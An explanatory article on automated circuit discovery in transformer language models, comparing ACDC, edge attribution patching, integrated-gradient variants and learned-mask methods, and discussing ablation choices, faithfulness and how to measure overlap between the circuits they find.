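# Agreement between automated circuit discovery methods on tasks with no hand-found reference

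## Circuits, edges and tasks with no reference answer

A circuit, in research on neural networks, is a subset of the connections inside a model that researchers claim performs a particular task, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained models into steps a person can follow. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments. Several algorithms now automate most of that search, an approach called automated circuit discovery. For a few tasks, researchers can score these algorithms against a circuit found by hand. Most tasks have no such reference, so researchers may instead check whether different methods find the same circuit. Nearly all the published evidence comes from small models, mainly GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion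 parameters.

### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, a small network that works on each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later component reads from that sum. A head in layer 9 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly.

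This additive design lets researchers draw the model as a computation graph whose nodes are the input, the heads, the MLP blocks and the final output. An edge carries one component's output to a later component, and a circuit is a subset of the edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

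That number depends on how the graph is drawn. Pythia-160m also has 12 layers of 12 heads, yet *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives it only 11,467 edges. Almost all of the gap comes from one convention. An attention head reads the residual stream three times, to form its query, key and value. The GPT-2 figure is 32,491 only if those three readings are counted as separate endpoints, while the Pythia graph merges them. So 4% of edges may cover a rather different amount of the model in one study than in another.

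### Breaking an edge to see what it does

Activation patching, the basic experiment, uses a pair of prompts. The clean prompt should elicit the behaviour, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". The corrupted prompt is the same except that the information that determines the answer is removed or changed, as in "The key on the cabinet".

The researcher runs the model on the clean input and on the corrupted input, storing every component's output each time. The researcher then runs the model on the clean input again, but gives one edge its stored corrupted value and lets everything downstream recompute. If the preference for "are" shrinks, that edge was carrying something the model used to produce the answer. The researcher can also do the reverse, restoring one clean value in a corrupted run and checking whether the right answer returns. The two tests can give different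 results. If a model has two parallel routes and either one is enough, corrupting one route changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back.

Replacing what an edge carries goes by the general name of ablation, and there are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation substitutes zero. It is simple, but later components may rely on the edge's typical value as a kind of constant, and taking that away can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task.
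- Mean ablation substitutes an average over many prompts, which keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what varies. The average can still be a value the model never produces. If the activations lie on a circle, their mean sits in the empty middle.
- Resample ablation, also called interchange ablation, substitutes the edge's value on a corrupted input. The replacement is at least a value the model really computes, though somebody has to construct suitable prompt pairs.

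The choice of ablation value affects which circuit a method finds. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which tests edges one after another and removes those whose ablation changes the output little. They preferred resample ablation because more interpretability projects had used it. But on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits were therefore known, ACDC did poorly with resampled values and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

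Once a method has proposed a circuit, the standard check is faithfulness: how closely the model behaves like the full model when every edge outside the circuit is ablated. Hanna and colleagues normalise it so that tasks with different scales become comparable:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here $b$ is the full model's task score on clean inputs, $b'$ is its score on corrupted inputs, and $m$ is its score on clean inputs when only the circuit's edges carry uncorrupted signals. A value of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole behaviour, and 0 means it scores no better than the full model does on corrupted inputs. The value can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that make the correct answer less likely. Other studies use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, where 0 is a perfect match and larger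 values are worse.

Either way, the score applies to the set of edges as a whole. Adding fifty idle edges to a faithful circuit would barely change the score, so a good score doesn't show that every edge in the set matters.

### Where an answer key comes from

The best-known hand-found circuit is for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measures how strongly the model prefers the right name by the logit difference, which is the raw output score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The full model averages 3.56. If a corruption leaves the two names about equally likely, a circuit that kept a difference of 3.0 would have a faithfulness of about 0.84 (3.0/3.56).

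Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct paths from each head to the final scores and found a few late heads with large effects. From what these heads attended to, they concluded that the heads copy names, and called them name movers. Next they patched the paths into the name movers to find the heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. They then traced back from those to the heads that detect the repetition. In total they found 26 heads in 7 classes, each with its own supporting experiments.

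Besides faithfulness, they tested completeness (whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (whether it contains anything irrelevant). The circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest tests. A set of backup heads starts copying the name only after the regular name movers have been ablated, so which components appear to matter depends on what the experimenter has already removed.

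A circuit of this kind becomes a reference circuit when someone uses it to score an automated method. Conmy and colleagues treated the scoring as a classification problem. Each edge in the graph is either in the reference or outside it, and a method's score rises with the reference edges it recovers and falls with the others it includes. Varying the method's strictness produces a curve of the share of reference edges recovered against the share of other edges included. In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) present this framing as a larger contribution than the ACDC algorithm, whose results they call relatively poor.

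The IOI reference circuit contains 1,041 edges. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include some extraneous edges and miss some important ones, and they describe their ground truth as "not 100% reliable". When a method disagrees with the reference, the error may therefore be in the reference.

References are also scarce. Conmy and colleagues had five to score against, two of them from the tiny compiled transformers. Researchers have since traced more behaviours by hand, including acronym prediction and extractive question answering, but the work is slow and depends on judgement about which components to test. A reference also applies to only one model. Layer 9, head 9 is a name mover in GPT-2 small, but knowing that doesn't help locate one in Pythia. Conmy and colleagues had no full reference for a sixth task, induction, in which the model completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia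 Durs" with "ley", so they used the number of edges and the KL divergence instead.

### A task with no key

Literal Sequence Copying is a cleaner relative of that induction task, and Bayat Makou and colleagues studied it in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten distractor words, and then the same five words again. The model should predict the target. The corrupted version replaces the repeated five words with fresh random ones, so that nothing signals what to copy. With words chosen here for illustration:

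| | Words 1–5 | Word 6 | Words 7–16 | Words 17–21 | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | river metal garden winter pencil | copper | table music forest engine window butter silver market doctor island | river metal garden winter pencil | copper |
| Corrupted | river metal garden winter pencil | copper | table music forest engine window butter silver market doctor island | ladder pocket summer bridge candle | none implied |

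The words' meanings don't help predict the answer, so the task isolates copying. The four larger models get at least 92.9% of prompts right, while the 70-million-parameter model gets between 30% and 67%, depending on how common the words are. The study was mainly about this effect of word frequency, so Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data, added a control condition that mixes the bands in natural proportions, and drew three datasets for each condition. Running ACDC on each model with each dataset gave 75 circuits for the same task.

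The two prompts are identical up to word 16, and these models process text strictly from left to right, so every component computes the same thing on both prompts up to that point. Resample ablation therefore leaves these computations unchanged for any proposed circuit. Any method that relies on this prompt pair tests edges only by what they carry at the last five words.

Researchers know roughly how transformers copy. Some heads record which token came before the current one, and induction heads use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. But nobody had traced the edges for this task in any Pythia model, so Bayat Makou and colleagues had no reference for setting ACDC's threshold. ACDC discards any edge whose effect is smaller than this threshold, so raising it makes the circuit smaller but less faithful.

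They tried 11 thresholds on the control condition, from $10^{-2}$ down to $10^{-6}$. For each circuit, they measured its size, its KL divergence from the full model, its accuracy on its own, and the model's accuracy with the circuit's edges ablated. They discarded any threshold that another beat on both size and divergence, and any whose circuit kept less than 80% of the full model's accuracy or had a divergence of 0.5 or more. A person then picked one threshold per model from the rest. In Pythia-410m, the chosen circuit has 3,444 of 80,581 edges. It keeps 96.8% of the model's accuracy, and ablating it reduces accuracy to zero.

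These tests are sensible, and each of the 75 circuits that passed them outperformed 100 random edge sets of its own size, but they don't settle which edges belong in a circuit. Lowering the threshold by one step expands the Pythia-410m circuit to 5,949 edges, and raising it by one step shrinks the circuit to 2,073. Across that range, the share of the circuit's accuracy that carries over from the control condition to the four frequency bands changes by only 2.5 percentage points. A reference would help decide between the three edge sets. Without one, researchers have to weigh size against fidelity.

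### What agreement could be evidence for

Suppose three methods returned the same few hundred edges for this task: ACDC, a method that estimates edge effects from gradients, and a method that trains an on/off switch for every edge. Whether their agreement is evidence that the edges are right depends on what "right" means. It can mean at least three things, and agreement is much stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

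The most modest claim is that the result is reproducible, meaning that another team with another method or a fresh sample of prompts would find these edges again. Agreement between methods is nearly direct evidence of this, which matters because there is little point in interpreting an edge that disappears on the next run. But a mistake can be reproducible too. Methods that use the prompt pair above all miss any effect of the first 16 words, and their agreement would look the same whether or not that omission mattered.

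A stronger claim is that the model's behaviour on the task depends causally on the edges. Agreement between methods is only indirect evidence for this. A direct test, which needs no reference, is to ablate the agreed edges and see whether performance collapses, or to ablate everything else and see whether performance holds up. Hanna and colleagues compared two gradient-based methods whose circuits both shared most of their components with hand-found references, and on several tasks one method's circuits were clearly more faithful than the other's. High overlap with a reference therefore doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and high overlap between two automated methods presumably doesn't either.

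The last claim is that the circuit is unique, meaning that no different set of edges would do the job as well. Phrases like "the IOI circuit" imply this. Agreement between methods suggests a single circuit but doesn't establish one, because the methods may all favour the same kind of edge, for example the one with the largest individual effect, and miss a second route through the model. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show that such routes exist. Disagreement would count against uniqueness but not against the causal claim, because two circuits with few edges in common might each be enough to sustain the task.

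## How each method chooses edges, and which steps the methods share

Two methods that run nearly the same calculation will return similar circuits whether or not the calculation is sound, so the strength of their agreement as evidence depends on how they work. ACDC removes edges one at a time. Edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variant with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) score each edge and keep the highest-scoring ones, while learned-mask methods train switches for all edges at once.

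### ACDC: removal from the output backwards

ACDC takes a graph $G$, pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold $\tau$. It starts with a circuit $H$ that contains the whole graph. It then works backward from the output, visiting each component only after everything that component feeds into.

At each component $v$, ACDC goes through the incoming edges. For an edge from $w$ to $v$, it ablates that edge on top of all the edges it has already removed, runs the prompts, and measures how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's. Conmy and colleagues remove the edge for good if

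$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence averaged over the prompts. Otherwise the edge stays. Whatever remains after the last component is the circuit.

The rule limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. In the worst case, 30,000 removals at $\tau = 0.0001$ could each add just under the threshold, leaving a very poor circuit with a total divergence of almost 3. This is one reason researchers have to check a circuit's faithfulness after ACDC has finished. The rule also treats helpful and harmful edges alike. An edge that pushes the model towards the wrong answer is part of how the full model behaves, so removing it raises the divergence and ACDC tends to keep it.

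ACDC's results can also depend on the order in which it tests edges, as they did in one experiment by Conmy and colleagues. They treat this order as a setting, and went through each component's incoming edges from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. If two edges carry the same signal and either is enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other still supplies the signal. It then keeps the second, because no other edge supplies that signal any more.

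Working backwards also helps ACDC remove edges that can no longer affect the output. Once it has removed every edge leaving a component, the edges entering that component each produce a difference of zero, so ACDC removes them too.

The main drawback is the compute required, since every edge needs a fresh run of the model over the prompts. GPT-2 small needs over 32,000 runs. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has 3.88 million edges, according to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024).

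### EAP: one gradient for every edge

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those runs with an estimate. Suppose an edge carries the value $e$ on the clean prompt and $e'$ on the corrupted one, and let $M$ be a task score such as the logit difference. Patching the edge changes $M$ by some amount that normally takes a separate run to measure. But a gradient gives the slope of $M$ at the clean point, and for a small change, slope times distance is a good approximation. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

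$$M(\text{clean, with } e \text{ set to } e') \approx M(\text{clean}) + (e' - e)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial e}$$

The last term is the estimated effect of patching.

The saving comes from the additive residual stream: changing what an edge carries by some amount changes the input of the component $v$ that it enters by exactly the same amount. The slope for the edge from $u$ to $v$ is therefore just the slope with respect to $v$'s input, whatever $u$ is. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, then

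$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives all the differences, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives all the slopes. Each edge's score is then a product of two stored vectors, so no edge needs its own run. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top $k$.

EAP can't use the KL divergence, ACDC's default metric. At the clean point, where nothing has changed yet, the divergence from the full model is zero. This is its minimum, so its slope is zero in every direction and every edge would score zero. EAP needs a task score instead, so in their standard forms ACDC and EAP don't measure quite the same thing.

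EAP's estimates can also be poor. When Syed and colleagues compared its scores with the real effects of patching on a small model that completes Python documentation strings, the scores explained only 27% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so EAP overstated effects by roughly a factor of two. For the outlying edges they examined, the metric curved as the edge's value moved from clean to corrupted, so a straight line drawn from the clean end overestimated the effect.

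Even so, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Keeping the top $k$ edges only requires a roughly correct ranking near the cutoff, so large errors in the scores may have little effect on which edges are kept.

### A case where the slope is zero

Overshooting is a fairly mild failure. EAP misses an edge altogether if the metric is flat at the clean point. This happens, for example, when the edge carries a single number $x$ that is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the metric is $\min(x, 1)$, which rises with $x$ up to 1 and then stays there.

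The edge carries everything the task needs, since patching it changes the metric from $\min(3, 1) = 1$ to $\min(0, 1) = 0$, an effect of size 1. But the metric is flat at $x = 3$, so EAP computes a score of $(0 - 3) \times 0 = 0$ and ranks the edge last.

Integrated gradients, a technique borrowed from research on which input words matter to a model, averages the slope along the path between the two values. The slope is 1 from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, a third of the path, and 0 from $x = 1$ to $x = 3$. The average is therefore 1/3, and the score is $(0 - 3) \times 1/3 = -1$. This equals the true effect of patching, which lowers the metric by 1.

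Hanna and colleagues built EAP-IG on this idea. They blend the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens at the model's input. With $\varepsilon$ for the clean embeddings and $\varepsilon'$ for the corrupted ones, the score is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(\varepsilon' + \tfrac{k}{m}(\varepsilon - \varepsilon')\right)$$

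This formula differs from EAP's only in averaging the slope over $m$ blends of the two prompts. With $m = 1$, the slope is taken only at the clean prompt, so the formula reduces to EAP's. Blending also makes the KL divergence usable, because its slope isn't generally zero at a partly corrupted input.

A handful of steps only approximates the full average. If $x$ moves evenly from 0 to 3 along the path, the example gives:

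| Calculation | Values of $x$ at which it takes the slope | Average slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patching | none | – | −1 |
| EAP | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, 2 steps | 1.5, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3 | 1/5 | −0.6 |
| EAP-IG, 10 steps | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, … 3 | 3/10 | −0.9 |
| Full integral | every value from 0 to 3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Average of the two ends | 0, 3 | 1/2 | −1.5 |

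Hanna and colleagues chose five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. Something like the two-step failure appeared in GPT-2 small, where EAP-IG with two steps produced an unfaithful circuit for Greater-Than, a task in which the model has to complete a date range with a later year. Every larger number of steps they tried worked well. The crude average of the slopes at the two ends did surprisingly well, and full EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks. Most of the benefit seems to come from taking a slope somewhere away from the clean point, and the exact path seems to matter less.

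This also fits what Hanna and colleagues found when they compared the scores with real patching. On every task, EAP-IG's scores correlated with the true effects at above 0.8, and more strongly than EAP's did. But its total error was about as large as EAP's, and its ranking of all edges was further from the true ranking than EAP's was. EAP-IG's ranking was generally closer only among the top 50 or so edges.

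### Blending inputs or blending activations

EAP-IG has two main versions, which can score the same edge differently. EAP-IG-inputs, by Hanna and colleagues (2024), blends the input embeddings, so every component in the model moves towards its corrupted state together. EAP-IG-activations, by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024), leaves the prompt clean and blends the outputs of one layer's components at a time. It repeats its steps for every layer, so it needs more compute as models get deeper. Both names come from *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025).

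The difference matters most when a model has redundant components. Suppose two components in different layers send $x$ and $y$ to the output, the metric is $\min(x + y, 1)$, and both values are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Either component alone is enough to keep the metric at 1, so patching only $x$ changes nothing ($\min(0 + 1, 1) = 1$). EAP also gives $x$ a score of 0.

The activation version moves $x$ from 0 to 1 while $y$ stays at 1. The metric stays constant, so the score is again 0. The input version moves $x$ and $y$ together. Their sum is below 1 for the first half of the path, so the average slope is 1/2 and each edge scores −0.5. The input version therefore selects both routes, the activation version and patching select neither, and ACDC would return exactly one.

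Besides approximating patching better, EAP-IG-inputs therefore measures an edge's contribution while the rest of the model is also losing its information, which is closer to conditions inside a small circuit. Hanna and colleagues found the input and activation versions about equally faithful in GPT-2 small. On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which includes models of up to 8 billion parameters, the input version did best on average and the activation version was competitive.

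### Learned masks: training all the switches together

Researchers use a learned mask to find a set of edges that work well together. Each edge gets a switch $g$, which is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. GPT-2 small has $2^{32491}$ possible settings, too many to try, so researchers let each switch take values between 0 and 1 during training and adjust all of them by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights fixed.

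Conmy and colleagues had already tested a mask over whole components, adapted from an older technique called Subnetwork Probing. Bhaskar and colleagues moved the switches to the edges and named the method Edge Pruning. In their version a component $v$ receives

$$\sum_{u} \left[\, g_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - g_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

When an edge's switch is 1, the edge carries $u$'s output from the current run. When the switch is 0, the edge carries $u$'s output from the corrupted prompt, which is the resample ablation ACDC uses. Values in between give a mixture of the two outputs.

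Mixtures are a problem because the final circuit must either include an edge or leave it out. In the $\min(x, 1)$ example, a switch set to $g$ gives $x = 3g$. The metric doesn't drop until $g$ falls below 1/3, so pressure to use fewer edges could push the switch down to 1/3 and leave it there. Rounding at 0.5 would then delete an edge that the task depends on completely.

Edge Pruning reduces this risk with randomness. Each switch has a learnable number. In every training step, the method adds random noise to this number, squashes the result to between 0 and 1, stretches that range to between −0.1 and 1.1, and clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many of the resulting values are exactly 0 or 1, so training regularly measures the full effect of removing the edge.

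The loss has two parts. The fidelity part is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. The sparsity part depends on the gap between the share of edges removed so far, $s$, and a target $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

The target rises steadily from zero during training, while gradient ascent adjusts the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to keep pushing the circuit towards it. Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble finding very small circuits with edge switches alone, so they added a switch for each component that turns off all its outgoing edges at once. After training, they round every switch to 0 or 1, for instance with a threshold of 0.5. In CodeLlama-13B, which is far larger than the models in most of this research, they found circuits with about 0.04% of the edges that matched the full model's performance on a logic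 task.

DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, looks similar but changes several of these choices. It can mask individual weights as well as edges, though only the edge version is comparable with the other methods. For a switch with learnable number $l$, it draws two uniform random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ and computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{T}\right), \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

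where $\sigma$ squashes any number to between 0 and 1 and $T$ is a temperature that controls how sharp the result is. The model always runs with a hard 0 or 1, so partly open switches never arise. A hard step has no useful gradient, so for the backward pass DiscoGP uses the gradient of the smooth value $s$ instead, a standard trick called the straight-through estimator.

DiscoGP also needs no corrupted prompts, because a closed switch delivers zero. Its loss has three parts:

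$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}$ is the negative log-probability that the circuit gives to the full model's own answer. The rest of the output distribution doesn't count directly, unlike with a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}$ applies to the edges outside the circuit. It is lowest when those edges, running without the circuit, spread their probability evenly over the possible answers.
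- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ is the average of $\sigma(l)$ over all edges, roughly the share of switches that are on.

The completeness term should affect which edges DiscoGP keeps when several routes can each solve the task. In the $\min(x + y, 1)$ example, Edge Pruning can drop either edge without hurting its fidelity, and its sparsity term favors doing so. DiscoGP's completeness term favors keeping both, because an edge left outside the circuit would still solve the task. The strength of this effect depends on the weight $\lambda_c$.

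*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP's three losses to speech models.

### From scores to a circuit

ACDC produces a circuit directly, and a mask only needs rounding. EAP and EAP-IG produce a list of edge scores, so the researcher still has to decide which edges to keep. The researcher can set a minimum score, which lets the circuit size vary, or use top-$k$, which fixes the size. For a single list of scores, both rules keep the highest-ranked edges and ignore how those edges connect.

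An edge does nothing unless it lies on a path from the input to the output. Suppose component A receives information through one edge with a score of 0.9 and passes it on through three edges with scores of 0.3 each. A cutoff of 0.5 keeps the incoming edge and drops all three outgoing ones, so the edge that remains has no path to the output. Component B has three weak incoming edges and one strong outgoing edge, and the same cutoff keeps only the outgoing edge. B then receives only corrupted values, so it outputs its corrupted value, just as if it were outside the circuit.

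Hanna and colleagues therefore delete components with no incoming or no outgoing edges, repeating until none are left. They also replaced top-$k$ with a greedy search, which builds the circuit backwards:

1. Start with only the output in the circuit.
2. List every unused edge that leads into a component already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the largest absolute score, along with the component it comes from.
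4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has $n$ edges.

Every edge added this way leads to the output, so a component like A can't occur, but one like B still can, because the search may run out of edges before it reaches the input. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the clean-up removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. EAP's 1,000-edge circuit kept 807 edges, compared with 916 for EAP-IG with the same metric. EAP had not given a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which is essential for high faithfulness on this task.

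So a circuit's stated size can be much larger than the number of edges that affect its output, and an overlap score may count the edges that have no effect unless someone removes them first. DiscoGP's training doesn't enforce connected paths either, and Yu and colleagues run a similar clean-up afterwards.

Researchers also have to choose whether to rank edges by absolute or signed score. Ranking by absolute score keeps edges that work against the right answer, which ranking by signed score leaves out. Mueller and colleagues use both, depending on whether they want circuits that behave like the model or perform well. The same EAP run can therefore produce two different circuits.

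### The shared steps, side by side

| Step | ACDC | EAP | EAP-IG (inputs) | Edge Pruning | DiscoGP (edges only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Heads and MLP blocks | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Corrupted prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Metric | KL divergence, or a task score | Task score only | Task score or KL divergence | KL divergence | Probability of the model's own answer, plus failure of the edges left out |
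| Local gradient | None | At the clean prompt | Averaged over blended prompts | No; gradients from many partly ablated runs | No; gradients from many partly ablated runs |
| Edges scored separately or jointly | One by one, given earlier removals | Separately | Separately | Jointly | Jointly |
| Token positions | One decision for all | Scores summed | Scores summed | One switch for all | One switch for all |
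| Ablation | Resample | Resample, estimated | Resample, estimated | Resample | Zero |
| Selection | Threshold on each removal | Top-$k$ or greedy | Top-$k$ or greedy | Rounding | Rounding |

These are the usual settings, and researchers can change many of them.

All five methods use the same graph and treat token positions the same way. They include or exclude an edge at every position in the prompt, although the model may use it at only one. EAP sums an edge's scores over positions, so an edge with +2 at one token and −2 at another scores 0. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured the effect of this cancellation for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges once with signed scores summed over positions and once with absolute scores, which can't cancel. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%,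 compared with 3.9% when they kept the ranking method fixed and changed only the prompts. ACDC and the mask-based methods don't sum scores, but they ablate an edge at every position together, so a helpful effect and a harmful one can still offset each other. Agreement among the five methods therefore can't rule out a mistake caused by pooling positions.

EAP and EAP-IG share the most steps. They use the same difference in activations and the same selection rules, and need to differ only in where they take the slope. If both select an edge, that mostly shows that the edge's high score isn't due only to the slope at the clean prompt, and it's weak evidence for anything else.

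ACDC is less closely related to these two. EAP estimates the effect of patching one edge while the rest of the model is intact. ACDC measures that effect directly, but only for the first edge it tests. After that, it tests each edge in a model that is already missing others. This difference can greatly affect the circuit as a whole. On the copying task in Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC.

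Scoring edges separately is probably part of the explanation, because a good approximation to patching wouldn't fix it. Mueller and colleagues also ranked edges by their exact patching effects. They scored each method by the average gap between its circuits' faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is best. On indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 0.49 and EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02. Exact patching used fewer prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

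ACDC and EAP aren't independent evidence when a researcher runs one on the other's output. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then running ACDC on the edges that remain, which worked better than EAP alone in their test. But ACDC can't restore an edge that EAP removed, so the two methods automatically agree on leaving those edges out. Similarly, a mask that starts from another method's scores may not be independent of that method.

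ACDC and Edge Pruning have nearly the same goal, a small set of edges that keeps the KL divergence low under resample ablation, but they search for it differently. ACDC makes thousands of irreversible decisions in a fixed order, while Edge Pruning adjusts all the edges together and can restore one it has turned off. If the two methods agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the search procedure, but it could still depend on the corrupted prompts that both use.

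DiscoGP shares the fewest steps with the other four methods, and it differs most from ACDC and EAP. It uses a different ablation, metric and search from either, and it doesn't use corrupted prompts. Edge Pruning trains its switches in much the same way as DiscoGP, but toward a different target. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They use "circuit" only for what ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning find, and call a DiscoGP result a "sheaf", meaning a set of edges that can perform the task with everything else switched off.

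Agreement between DiscoGP and ACDC would be fairly strong evidence that an edge matters, but disagreement is hard to interpret because both methods could be right and still return different edges. With resample ablation, an edge outside the circuit still carries everything that the clean and corrupted prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. With zero ablation, that edge carries nothing, so the circuit must also include the edges that supply this shared information.

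Yu and colleagues see this as a flaw in resample ablation. On indirect object identification, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between what an edge carries on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.597 when the corrupted prompt was an unrelated sentence. They conclude that ablated edges keep leaking information about the task. That doesn't quite follow, since matched prompts are meant to differ only in the deciding detail, and a small difference in direction may carry all of that detail.

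Their comparison shows how much the choice matters. Under zero ablation, ACDC's circuit got 51.6% of the indirect-object prompts right, about the same as guessing between the two names. DiscoGP's edge-only circuit, with a similar number of edges, got 100%. But they had selected ACDC's circuit under a different kind of ablation, while DiscoGP had trained on zero ablation.

The same method can be run with different ablations. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP on GPT-2 small with resampled values and with averages, then tested both sets of circuits with resample ablation. The average gap from perfect faithfulness was 0.03 for circuits found with resampled values and 0.29 for those found with averages. Researchers who compare ACDC and DiscoGP at their usual settings therefore can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the search and how much from the ablation. Running both with the same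 ablation would separate these effects, but it would also make the methods less independent.

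## How far circuits from different methods overlap

EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect that ACDC measures, so their circuits should resemble ACDC's. In five Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the Jaccard overlap with ACDC's circuits ranged from 0.25 to 0.60, where 1 means identical circuits. These overlaps are hard to interpret without knowing how much two random circuits of the same size would overlap, and whether the circuits being compared can both perform the task.

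### Measuring overlap

Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges and two methods each return a circuit of 100 edges, with 50 edges in common. The Jaccard overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit, which is 50/150 or 0.33. Containment is the share of one circuit's edges that are also in the other, which is 50/100 or 0.5. The two methods also agree on 90% of the graph's edges, because both include the same 50 and both leave out the same 850, but this figure would be high for any two small circuits.

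It's easy to misread a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 as meaning that the circuits share a third of their edges, when they actually share half. If both circuits have $n$ edges and share a fraction $s$ of them, they have $sn$ edges in common and $2n - sn$ edges between them. Dividing one by the other gives

$$J = \frac{s}{2-s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

Some overlap would occur by chance. If each circuit is a random draw of a fraction $p$ of the graph's $N$ edges, they share about $p^2N$ edges and have $2pN - p^2N$ between them, so

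$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

For circuits that hold 1% of the graph, this is 0.005, which is negligible. For circuits that hold 30%, it is 0.18.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that researchers often use to compare two people's labels for the same items, corrects for chance. It treats each method as labelling every edge "in" or "out", and compares the observed rate of agreement $P_o$ with the rate $P_e$ that random labelling would produce:

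$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

For circuits of equal size, both methods include a fraction $ps$ of the graph and both leave out $1 - 2p + ps$, so $P_o = 1 - 2p + 2ps$. Random labelling agrees at a rate of $P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p + 2p^2$. Substituting these gives

$$\kappa = \frac{2ps - 2p^2}{2p - 2p^2} = \frac{s-p}{1-p}$$

Identical circuits have a kappa of 1, and random ones average 0. In the example, kappa is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.44. For very small circuits $p$ is close to zero, so kappa is nearly the same as the shared fraction.

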